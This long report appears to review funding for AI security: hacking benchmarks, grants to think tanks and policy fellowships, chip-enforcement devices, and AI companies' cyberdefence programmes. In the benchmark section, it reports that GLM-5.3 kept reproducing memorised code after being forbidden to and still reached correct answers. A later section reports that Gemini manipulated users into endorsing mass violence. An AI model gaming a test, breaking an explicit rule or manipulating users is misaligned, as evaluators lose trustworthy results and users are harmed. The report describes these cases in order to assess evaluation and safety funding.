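Cybench appeared when leading models were still poor hackers. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote in its account of 2026 tests on Claude Mythos Preview that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. In November 2025 Irregular wrote that models had begun to reach the top of even the most complicated tests. Cybench was not the hardest of these, so it probably can't distinguish between today's leading models. Anthropic, which began its cyber evaluations with Cybench, also used CyberGym and ExploitBench for Mythos 5. Both benchmarks measure whether a model can find new flaws.

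### What testers use now

The newer tests require a model to combine many steps. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* distinguishes three types of test. Quizzes mainly show what a model knows or refuses to answer, while capture-the-flag challenges suit narrow skills such as exploiting one flaw. The third type simulates a whole network, where an attacker has to find a way in, move between machines and recover from failed attempts, as a real intruder would.

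Irregular's own version, CyScenarioBench, came out in December 2025. That month GPT-5.2-Codex did well on narrow technical tasks but struggled to complete longer scenarios, so a benchmark like Cybench would have measured the danger incompletely. By October 2026 GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, could finish three of 13 scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular called this the best result it had recorded for an open-weight model.

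Memorisation distorts the newer tests as well. In one, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which can reveal the altered part. Cutting off the internet doesn't prevent this. When Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing memorised code, it repeatedly did so anyway and still reached correct answers, so a tester who checked only the answers would have missed both the memorisation and the rule-breaking.

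Success rates can also understate the risk. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time may look harmless, but if each attempt costs $10, the average cost of a success is only $500. Irregular therefore also calculates the expected cost per success. RAND's estimates of theft similarly didn't account for repeated attempts.

These changes make the timing of grants important. The Berkeley project is meant to cover an attack from start to finish, which fits the direction of the field, but its funding is spread over three years, until about June 2028. Models went from beginner tasks to multi-stage attacks in roughly two years. If the team settles the test's design early in the grant and doesn't publish it until near the end, the test could be too easy by then. Coefficient Giving could reduce this risk by paying for regular new scenarios, some of them kept private.

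### From a score to protection

Even an excellent benchmark can help protect a model's weights from theft only if a developer acts on the result, for example by moving a dangerous model to a more secure network. The developer could instead filter users' requests, which makes misuse harder but does nothing to prevent theft.

Filters are also of little use once a model's weights have been stolen. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks in its 2026 incidents, which happened because testers had switched those safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. A thief could also run the model without safeguards, so a high score on a hacking test is a reason to spend more on guarding the weights, even if the public version of the model refuses every request to attack.

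## Think tanks and policy fellowships

Hacking tests improve security only if someone acts on the results. Government officials who do so often get advice from think tanks or technically trained colleagues, and donors have funded both. Open Philanthropy gave about $122 million to three think tanks between 2019 and 2025, nearly four times the total of its six gifts to RAND. Most of the $122 million was general support, so outsiders can connect only a small part of it to AI security.

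### How a salary becomes advice

General support pays an organisation's running costs and lets its managers choose what to study. The largest example is Open Philanthropy's support for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Open Philanthropy launched CSET in January 2019 with $55 million over five years (Open Philanthropy, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, later became president of RAND.

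The money first paid for CSET's founding team, which included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy and a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. CSET's director of strategy, Helen Toner, had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. The team planned to follow technology in other countries, write reports and briefings with practical options for officials, and prepare staff and students for policy jobs. The donor's role becomes harder to trace at each step from hiring to policy. If a CSET researcher joins a government department and helps write a security rule three years later, the grant contributed something, but so did the researcher's earlier career and everyone else who worked on the rule.

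A think tank's report can also influence what a donor funds next. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, which Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). It then used Danzig's argument in its case for funding CSET. Danzig thought that national security officials often focused too much on having better technology than their rivals. Superiority doesn't prevent accidents or what he called emergent effects, which arise from a whole system and can't be found in any one part. His example was the First World War, which he saw as an emergent consequence of how countries had adapted to new technology. Open Philanthropy feared that AI could produce similar dangers, such as an arms race or a country striking first because it expects to lose its weapons if it waits.

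This national security concern has little to do with stolen weights. Protecting weights helps a country keep its lead, which Danzig thought officials already valued too highly. The two positions are compatible if the leading country uses the extra time for safety checks, as Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped in 2019.

Open Philanthropy published unusually detailed reservations about the CSET grant. It said that it might be too early to give useful advice on such a speculative subject, and that drawing officials' attention to AI might lead to harmful early regulation. It also said that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He later left, and Dewey Murdick was the director when CSET announced its enlarged funding. The last of the three grants added about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million a year under the first, so Open Philanthropy evidently still had confidence in the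 centre without its founder.

### The grants to three think tanks

The third recipient, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is a newer think tank that works only on AI.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Launch of the centre, over five years |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8,000,000 | General support, particularly for security and AI |
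| CSET | August 2021 | $38,920,000 | The same, over three years |
| CNAS | 2022 | $4,816,710 | AI policy and governance, over three years |
| IAPS | January 2024 | $3,011,895 | Salaries and operating costs |
| IAPS | April 2024 | $828,049 | Salaries and operating costs |
| IAPS | April 2025 | $11,510,081 | General support, over two years |

Good Ventures lists the $8 million grant to CSET, and Open Philanthropy describes the larger grant that followed in August. The three CSET grants total $101.9 million, consistent with CSET's statement that its main funder had raised the total above $100 million. In another news item, CSET gives the August grant as $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder's figure.

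The amount for CNAS comes from Open Philanthropy, but the same grant is listed elsewhere as about $5.1 million, probably because the funder increased it after the award. The funder also changed the amount of the first IAPS grant six months later, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. CNAS reportedly received a further $8.3 million in 2025 for its AI Security and Stability Program, which would bring the total for the three think tanks to about $130 million.

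The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) received $3.8 million in grants made in 2024 and about $5.8 million a year starting in April 2025, an increase of about half. Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (April 2024)* covers the smaller 2024 grant, and its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* covers the latest one.

### How much of the work concerns AI security

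CSET, Coefficient Giving's largest think tank grantee, does not appear to have been its main source of AI security research. In its 2025 appeal for donors, the funder credited RAND and CNAS with work on model weights and chips, but praised CSET for data on AI investment, semiconductors and governance that officials and journalists can use.

RAND had studied weight theft, so CNAS probably did more of the work on chips. A chip with an enforcement mechanism might, for example, run at full speed only with a valid licence. This could make smuggled hardware less useful, but it would not stop an intruder from copying weights and running them on other chips.

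CSET covers far more than AI security. The Hewlett Foundation, another American donor, gave the centre $275,000 in October 2024. The foundation's *Georgetown University* mentions the future of work, military uses of AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, and competition and cooperation between countries. Research on protecting model weights might come under cybersecurity, which is only one of these subjects.

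IAPS has a narrower focus, which Good Ventures lists as AI policy and standards, international governance, and compute governance (rules about the chips and data centres that AI needs). If each subject received a third of the money and all the compute work counted as AI security, about $5.1 million of the IAPS grants would have gone to security. This figure is uncertain because some research on standards may also concern security, while much research on compute may concern exports.

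The evidence does not support a precise estimate, and any estimate depends heavily on CSET. If AI security accounted for 10 per cent of CSET's grants, half of the CNAS grant and a third of the IAPS grants, all of which are guesses, the total would be about $18 million, or 15 per cent of the $122 million. Raising CSET's share from 10 to 20 per cent would add about $10 million, more than twice the whole CNAS grant. Staff time would be a better basis for an estimate than the number of publications, since a publication count gives a year-long threat study the same weight as a short commentary.

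### Paying for technical staff in government

Fellowships avoid a weakness of reports, which officials may never read. In January 2022 Open Philanthropy committed $2,869,940 to its own Technology Policy Fellowship, which trained people and matched them with full-time posts in AI or biosecurity policy. With 15 fellows, that came to about $191,000 each, including grants to some host organisations and running costs.

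Five fellows went to government offices and ten to think tanks and other non-profits. Three joined health organisations, so they probably worked on biosecurity. One joined the cybersecurity agency CISA, the host closest to AI security. Another joined CSET, so the same donor funded both the think tank and a fellow working there.

The programme became an independent non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, after its first year. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and recruited staff there. He found that people who understood the technology often had no policy experience, which made them risky to hire, and that few programmes could train them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he described how Horizon tries to solve this. Fellows first take about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policy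 works and how to write for officials. They then talk to possible hosts, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds a placement of one or two years.

Most Horizon fellows received a base salary of $105,000 a year in 2023, and recent graduates received $70,000. Horizon kept salaries well below those of technology companies because it wanted people who would later accept government pay. It may therefore attract few experienced security engineers, as Open Philanthropy did in 2018, although policy jobs need different skills from data centre jobs.

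Zwetsloot said fellows had examined AI tools for unfair treatment, studied technology infrastructure in Africa and investigated biotechnology research in Russia. One had helped run a federal programme that distributed free COVID tests and masks. None of these examples involved protecting AI systems from theft.

Later fellows worked on restricting chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* describes one who supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another who studied them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers them. Both received offers to stay in government. According to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, every fellow who had completed the programme so far had remained in policy or public service.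 That is a good early result for a training programme, but it is weak evidence of an effect on AI security because former fellows may work on any subject.

### The charge that one donor had too much influence

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who led work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal also had such a fellow, who had come directly from OpenAI. A 1970 law on exchanges of government staff allowed the arrangement.

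Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. They feared that the fellows would direct Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that Open Philanthropy wanted a licensing system for AI, whose requirements only a few large companies could meet. Strict security requirements could also exclude small companies, which can't afford an SL5 data centre. Fewer would be excluded if the requirements applied only to the most dangerous models, which small companies are unlikely to build.

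Lazzaro described the influence as covert, which is too strong for the first group because Open Philanthropy's grant page lists all 15 fellows and their hosts. The fellowship cost about 4 per cent of the nearly $69 million that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent on lobbying the federal government in 2022. But cost is a poor measure of influence here, because fellows work on the Senate staffs that lobbyists have to persuade.

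Open Philanthropy and Horizon denied that the donor controlled the fellows. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine, quoted by the conservative magazine The New American, said that Horizon's founders had started the programme as consultants until they could set up their own organisation. He rejected concerns that the funder had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he had run the project independently from the start. He said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want a particular policy outcome. The hosts and fellows decide what to work on. He replied to critics of the fellows' industry backgrounds that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

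These replies answer the charge that Open Philanthropy told fellows what to write, for which there is no public evidence. They are less convincing about the choice of which fellows to fund. A donor who pays for AI and biosecurity fellows, but not for experts on consumer protection, changes which subjects a busy office has the staff to work on, even if the donor never speaks to a fellow.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made a broader accusation, quoted by the Washington Examiner, that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write laws about AI. The accusation confuses the funder with the companies, since most of the money came from Moskovitz and Tuna. However, Open Philanthropy did have a link to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Horizon had placed fellows with both parties, nine in Republican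 congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and some fellows have published criticism of the more apocalyptic claims about AI.

Influence is hard to prove. For example, Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign buyers of advanced chips. His office did not answer the newspaper's question about whether the fellow had helped with it. Banks might well have introduced the bill anyway, since many Republicans who worry about China support chip restrictions.

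### RAND and President Biden's order on AI

The accusation against RAND was more specific. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October. They had worked especially on section 4, which required developers of certain powerful models to report to the government on training and safety tests.

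Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny about the report (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz asked RAND to explain its part in the order and name everyone who had worked on it. He pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023. He also mentioned $16 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, and Matheny's ties to Horizon and to the trust that oversees Anthropic. In a separate dispute about research on misinformation, he accused RAND of supporting government censorship of social media.

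A RAND spokesperson had described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND also said that Matheny had no role in crafting the order and that its researchers had given technical help when policymakers asked for it. But according to the Washington Examiner, Matheny said at an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the coming order and new export controls. These accounts can all be true, because RAND's research could have informed the order without Matheny helping to write it.

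RAND therefore very likely influenced the order, and its drafts are better evidence of this than the six matching recommendations, which other advisers may have made too. It is much less certain that Open Philanthropy's money paid for that influence. Of the $16 million that Cruz cited, $10.5 million arrived in October 2023, the month of the signing, so it can hardly have paid for much of the work. Open Philanthropy's earlier gift of $5.5 million is more likely to have done so, because it helped set up RAND's research fund, but no public record connects that fund to the drafts.

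Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, which it was not. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had listed harm from premature AI regulation among the risks of funding CSET. By 2023, some of its critics thought, as Cruz did, that it wanted too much regulation, while others thought it distracted Congress from the rules that mattered most.

### Why the largest donor wants others to pay

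Coefficient Giving argues that policy groups should not depend on one donor, because a think tank's donors affect who will listen to it, whereas a charity that distributes medicine can do the same work with anyone's money. A right-of-centre group benefits from recognisably right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Coefficient Giving cites conservative groups as an example of promising recipients that may not suit Good Ventures. It therefore mostly advises other donors on their own gifts instead of pooling their money in a central fund, and it has sometimes offered to match what they give.

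Its other reason is that a dominant donor's mistakes affect the whole field. The organisation says it was slow to recognise that more capable models had made technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund had already begun to pay for some.

CSET is still far from having diversified funding. Hewlett's one-year grant of $275,000 was about 2 per cent of the annual amount from Open Philanthropy's last large grant. Horizon appears to have more varied funders, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. However, Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner.

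Horizon's later donors are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which people deposit money and later recommend where it should go. The tax filings name the manager but not the donor, so the money could come from many new donors or a few old ones. The filing for the larger payment even gives its purpose as "health". Such gifts may make an organisation less dependent on Good Ventures, but a sceptical senator still couldn't tell who is paying.

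If twenty donors follow recommendations from Coefficient Giving's staff, a think tank will have more donors, but the same staff will still have chosen it. Donors who employ their own advisers, or reject some of the recommendations, would do more to correct the blind spots that worry the funder.

Depending on one group of donors has since become a greater political liability. In September 2026 the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and one of its under secretaries called the movement's ideology "dangerous" (Forlini 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A think tank that wants to advise the Pentagon on protecting AI systems now has a practical reason to find donors outside that movement. More money alone could make its position worse. Leicht warns in *The Flood* that AI safety money provokes opposition when it reaches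 Washington through a few conspicuous organisations, and recommends building a wider range of groups before spending much more.

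## Money from other donors and from AI companies

Several smaller donors who share Coefficient Giving's worries about catastrophic risk also fund AI security, and AI companies fund security work outside their own companies. The companies offer much larger sums, mostly to help other organisations protect ordinary software against AI-assisted attacks. The independent donors are more interested in AI chips and the companies that train AI models, but few of their published grants are specifically for preventing the theft of model weights.

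### Chips that resist their owners

Jaan Tallinn gives money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which runs grant rounds for him and sometimes for other donors. One round in 2024 was for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", devices that would enforce agreed rules on an AI chip or let outsiders check that its owner was following them. The fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists nine recommended grants totalling $4.1 million. Tallinn was to give $2.7 million, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with AI risk) $1 million, and Blake Borgeson $0.4 million.

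About three-quarters of the money was for three companies: Earendil ($1,342,000 for two projects), Amodo Design ($1,229,000) and TamperSec ($461,000). All of Tallinn's share was for these companies, while the Future of Life Institute supported universities and research non-profits. All nine grants are for general support, so the best public clue to the work is a project's name, such as Earendil's "Security Layers Project".

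The stated aim of the round was to verify international or commercial agreements about AI, not to prevent theft. A chip's owner will help to defend it against thieves, but under an agreement the owner is the one who might cheat, and the chip is in the owner's building. A casing that withstands an owner with tools and plenty of time should also withstand a burglar, and the SL5 standard requires chips that resist physical tampering. The grants may therefore also help to protect model weights, though a better casing would not stop a thief who gets in through software.

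Tallinn also gave the company Saturn Data $500,000 in 2024 for prototypes of such devices, according to Longterm Wiki. That grant and his gift to the Institute for Security and Technology both came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Initiative Committee. The fund's *Initiative Committee* page advises people with proposals to apply to the fund's main process instead, because the committee mostly doesn't answer messages.

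### How Tallinn's fund chooses

In the main process, evaluators called recommenders each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at every applicant, depending on how much the applicant has already received. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders to decide how much money to entrust to each. Software then simulates many ways of dividing the money, people revise their numbers after discussion, and Tallinn can adjust the result. The method favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable.

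The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a recommendation of $1,022,000 for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Of the three groups of recommenders with money to allocate, the one that specialised in freedom recommended $749,000, the main group recommended $274,000, and the one that specialised in fairness recommended nothing.

Most of the 2025 round had little to do with AI security. Besides RAND, the closest recipients were Palisade Research ($1,133,000), which studies dangerous abilities of AI models, including hacking; AI Lab Watch ($371,000), which tracks what AI companies do about safety; and OAISIS ($251,000), which supports whistleblowers at those companies. The money was for general support in each case. Five more recipients have "secure" or "security" in their names. Two, SecureBio and SecureDNA, work on biological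 threats. The other three were to receive a total of $1.3 million, but their names alone are not enough evidence to count that as AI security funding.

Palisade had already received $205,000, but Tallinn promised the remaining $928,000 only as a match for outside donations. The fund introduced matching pledges in 2025 partly to make its grantees less dependent on a single donor, a goal Coefficient Giving shares.

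### Longview's call for limits on outgoing data

Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs several funds, has addressed weight theft more directly. Its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* invites applications for a planned $2 million to $10 million in funding. One of the round's top priorities is a secure version of the limit on outgoing data that RAND and the SL5 Task Force proposed. Software can impose a basic limit easily, but an insider with the right access could switch it off, and a state might break it.

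Longview offered to fund competitions in which some teams build limiters and others try to defeat them, perhaps for large prizes. A competition would help settle whether such a limit works, which RAND's experts disputed, but it would not show how badly the limit would disrupt a company's work.

The call favours devices that could be ready within one to five years, preferably as additions to existing Nvidia chips. An add-on is probably easier to attack than the built-in features the SL5 standard requires, but donors can pay for a prototype without waiting for the next generation of chips.

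Much of the rest of the call is about export controls and treaties. For example, Longview wants a way to prove where a chip is by timing its replies to servers in known places, which would help find smuggled chips but not stolen weights. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can't be more than about 500 kilometres away. Its owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it seem closer.

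Longview hasn't published a list of awards from the call, so the range of $2 million to $10 million shows only what it planned to spend. Longview may have funded some of the work privately. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* reports support for 18 organisations between December 2024 and September 2025 and offers its report on those grants to people considering a gift of more than $100,000.

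More is known about Longview Philanthropy's public fund. Of its listed grants, the closest to security is $100,000 in 2023 to FAR.AI, a research non-profit that Longview says found vulnerabilities in superhuman AI. According to Longview, staff investigate an organisation's governance before making a grant and check in regularly afterwards, asking each time whether and how the money has made the world better.

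### Foresight, Founders Pledge and a fast-moving fund

The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* describes a standing call for security technology. The call covers the protection of advanced AI systems along with energy, nuclear and other critical infrastructure, so only part of it is AI security as this report uses the term. Staff review applications every quarter, send the strong ones to technical advisers and aim to decide within eight weeks. The institute may pay for a large project in stages that depend on progress.

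The call lists four earlier projects without giving amounts: hacking challenges for AI models, training for professionals on securing their companies' language models, a database of AI security incidents, and a study of how attackers might defeat cryptographic protections such as watermarks. Grants typically range from $10,000 to a little over $300,000, so the four together could have received from about $40,000 to $1.2 million. The institute is now changing the programme's focus and plans to fund only a few exceptional projects in its third-quarter round.

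Founders Pledge publishes exact sums, but its recent AI grants aren't for protecting AI companies. Its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants that its staff chose to address regulators' limited capacity to test models and the weakness of the institutions that use the tests. The largest was $500,000 for FAR.AI to measure whether AI models manipulate people. Another $200,000 paid for similar tests by Apart Research, the non-profit that co-runs the Heron security fellowship. An earlier Founders Pledge grant of $1.0 million to RAND is more likely to have supported security work, though its purpose isn't known.

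The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors for urgent projects. It doesn't appear to have published any security grants. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the fund as a backer of a research programme on alignment rather than security, alongside OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

### The AI companies' joint research fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and in October 2023 they helped set up a research fund of over $10 million. Part of that money is philanthropic, because Tallinn and three foundations also contributed. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* names these contributors but doesn't give each one's share.

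The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, lists 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who together had received more than $5 million. Three of the project titles clearly concern hacking. Morgan State University was to compare people's performance in security work with and without AI tools. Nemesys Insights proposed a benchmark for attacks on industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as power stations, and a study of how much AI helps people carry out such attacks. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign was to test AI agents that can operate a computer.

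The amounts for individual projects aren't public. The fund's cybersecurity call offered $350,000 to $600,000 each for studies lasting up to a year, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants. If that call funded all three projects, they received between $1.05 million and $1.8 million in total. The Illinois project may instead have been funded through a separate call on AI agents.

These three measure how well AI can carry out attacks, as do the benchmarks Open Philanthropy funded. None of the 11 titles mentions the security of a developer's own systems.

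### OpenAI's grants, credits and foundation

OpenAI began its Cybersecurity Grant Program in 2023 with $1 million, to be awarded in increments of $10,000 as cash or credits for using its models. OpenAI strongly preferred practical tools for defenders and excluded offensive work. Nearly all of the projects it suggested were about ordinary computer security, such as repairing software flaws automatically or helping investigators after a break-in. One would also help protect AI models by improving confidential computing on the chips that run them.

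After two years OpenAI had funded 28 projects, fewer than 3 per cent of over 1,000 applications, according to GrantExec, another grants website. Some studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model will read. That work protects AI systems, but not against the theft of weights. If the projects shared the original $1 million equally, each received less than $36,000, compared with an average of over $450,000 in the joint fund's 2025 group.

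OpenAI has since committed $10 million in model credits through the same programme. OpenAI names four initial recipients: Socket and Semgrep, which look for dangerous code in the components that software companies reuse, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which use AI models alongside human specialists to find flaws.

The companies also cooperate on open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Automated tools now send these volunteers more reports of possible flaws than they can check. In March 2026, Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI put up $12.5 million to help the volunteers sort the reports and fix the real problems (Almeida, 2026, *Linux Foundation Launches $12.5M for Open Source AI Security*). These seven funders belong to five corporate groups, since Microsoft owns GitHub and DeepMind is part of Google.

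By far the largest commitment came from OpenAI. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, on 3 September 2026, the company promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training, technical support and partnerships. The first beneficiaries are American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and non-profits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*.

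The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, has a separate programme. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba announced in 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. In cybersecurity, the foundation expects to focus on important organisations that can't afford strong defences, and it also wants to prepare for new threats from more advanced AI. As of October 2026, no separate sum for cybersecurity, or any payment for it, appears to be public. The $50 million the foundation has announced for community organisations, described in OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, isn't for security.

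### Whose systems the money protects

| Source of money | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn and two other donors, chip round | $4.1 million | Checking how owners use AI chips |
| Tallinn, Saturn Data | $500,000 | The same |
| Tallinn, RAND's centre | $1.0 million | General support |
| Longview, chip call | $2 million to $10 million planned | Chip controls, including protection of weights |
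| AI Safety Fund, three hacking projects | Not public | Measuring AI as an attacker |
| OpenAI, Cybersecurity Grant Program | $1 million, then $10 million in credits | Mostly ordinary software |
| Five corporate groups, open source | $12.5 million | Ordinary software |
| OpenAI, Daybreak | $1 billion, largely in kind | Essential services |
| OpenAI Foundation, cybersecurity | Not public | Mainly poorly defended organisations |

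Almost all of the identifiable security money from AI companies is for systems that belong to someone else. But grants are a poor guide to what developers spend on their own security, because developers pay for it through salaries, equipment and contracts with firms such as Irregular.

The pattern is weaker among independent donors, who pay more attention to AI chips and AI companies. But their clearest set of grants is about enforcing agreements, and Longview's plan for model weights has no public awards. Excluding Coefficient Giving, very little published funding is explicitly for preventing model theft.

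Both choices make sense. A developer already has a reason to guard its weights, and if its models make hacking easier, helping the victims may reduce the harm and the political reaction. Subsidised access may also win future customers. Tallinn and Longview have no product to sell to a water utility, and their few million dollars would do little to secure national infrastructure.

### What a company can give that a foundation can't

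The $1 billion for Daybreak is about 30 times the total of Open Philanthropy's six gifts to RAND, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Credit can't pay an engineer's salary as cash can, because it buys only OpenAI's services, at a price OpenAI sets. It also probably costs the company less than its face value. Finding more flaws does little for a small utility with nobody to install repairs, so the commitment's value to such utilities depends largely on how much of it is training and technical support.

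For some work, access to models matters more than money. Only the developer can let a tester examine an unreleased model or give defenders a version with fewer restrictions on hacking tasks. For example, Coefficient Giving could pay for OpenMined's software, but Google DeepMind had to agree before anyone could use it on Gemini.

### Criticising the funder

That dependence also makes criticism riskier. A tester who loses a grant can look for another donor, but only the company can provide access to its unreleased models. This risk matters a great deal for researchers who are supposed to measure how dangerous the company's models are, but little for a water utility that uses subsidised software, because nobody relies on the utility to judge OpenAI.

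FAR.AI provides some evidence that grantees can criticize companies that help fund them. It has received money from the AI Safety Fund, to which Google contributed, and it reported that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though the model refused the same request when made directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. But the AI Safety Fund grant was for a different project, so the case doesn't show that a company fund would knowingly pay for damaging findings about a contributor.

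The AI Safety Fund's management has also become less independent of the companies. When the Frontier Model Forum announced the first grants in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, it called the outside manager, Meridian, an "independent administrator". Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over the fund. Pooling the money still prevents any one company from being a grantee's only funder, but all four companies have an interest in avoiding some of the same questions.

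A funder can avoid criticism by choosing other subjects, without censoring anyone. The companies' published grants pay for tests of hacking ability and for better defences elsewhere, but none pays for outsiders to examine how well a contributing company protects its own weights. Tallinn's fund has supported a group that monitors AI companies and another that helps their employees report wrongdoing. He was an early investor in Anthropic, so he isn't a complete outsider, but his grants show that some questions about AI companies are easier to fund with money from elsewhere.

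## How the sums compare with alignment funding

Neither field has an official funding total. The best available comparison adds up Coefficient Giving's public grants, because other donors publish too few security grants to compare. The result depends heavily on how security is defined. By the fullest estimate, alignment research received about 33 times as much as security under the narrowest definition and about three times as much under the broadest.

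### Three counts of security grants

The narrow count includes grants that Open Philanthropy described as security research or training, plus the grant to Pattern Labs. The middle count adds grants for tools, services and tests of hacking ability. The broad count adds grants to RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the two think tanks whose security research Coefficient Giving has singled out.

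| Count | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Pattern Labs | $6,800,000 |
| Narrow | University of Oxford | $264,666 |
| Narrow | Georgetown University, fellowship (2021) | $246,564 |
| Narrow | Georgetown University, fellowship (2022) | $239,061 |
| Narrow | Conjecture | $223,134 |
| Narrow | Berryville Institute | $150,000 |
| Narrow | Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 |
| Narrow | Stanford University, machine learning security | $100,000 |
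| | Narrow total | $8.2 million |
| Middle | OpenMined (2025) | $10,943,400 |
| Middle | OpenMined (2023) | $6,000,000 |
| Middle | University of California, Berkeley, benchmark | $3,390,000 |
| Middle | Stanford University, benchmark | $2,937,000 |
| Middle | New York University, benchmark | $2,077,350 |
| Middle | University of Maryland, benchmark | $1,721,079 |
| Middle | University of Illinois, zero-knowledge proofs | $615,000 |
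| Middle | Straumli, benchmark | $400,000 |
| Middle | Wavefront Security | $206,464 |
| | Middle total, including narrow | $36.5 million |
| Broad | RAND, six gifts | $32,000,000 |
| Broad | CNAS (2022) | $4,816,710 |
| Broad | CNAS, security programme (2025, reported) | $8,300,000 |
| | Broad total, including middle | $81.6 million |

The Pattern Labs grant makes up 83 per cent of the narrow total, although its page doesn't mention AI. Without it, the narrow total would be $1.4 million. The Oxford grant is much smaller but has the clearest purpose. Open Philanthropy's *University of Oxford AI Cybersecurity Project* describes two years of work, led by Brianna Rosen and Ciaran Martin, on securing advanced AI systems against cyber theft. This appears to be the only grant in the table whose public description mentions theft.

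The broad total is an upper bound because it includes a CNAS grant for general AI policy and all the money RAND received in the six gifts, some of which paid for China studies and graduate training.

Including grants to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would add $101.9 million, more than all the other grants combined, and bring the total to $183.5 million. But CSET studies so many subjects that this total would reflect the size of one think tank more than spending on security.

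The narrow total excludes three borderline grants. Longterm Wiki's *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* records $2,123,463 for Palisade, which studies deception and persuasion by AI models as well as hacking. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Red-teaming Bootcamp* describes $100,000 for a one-week course on how AI systems fail, for people outside machine learning. Including these two grants would raise the narrow total to $10.4 million. The third, $240,597 to the Institute for Security and Technology, is easier to exclude because it funded work on chip export controls.

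### Alignment grants and the ratios
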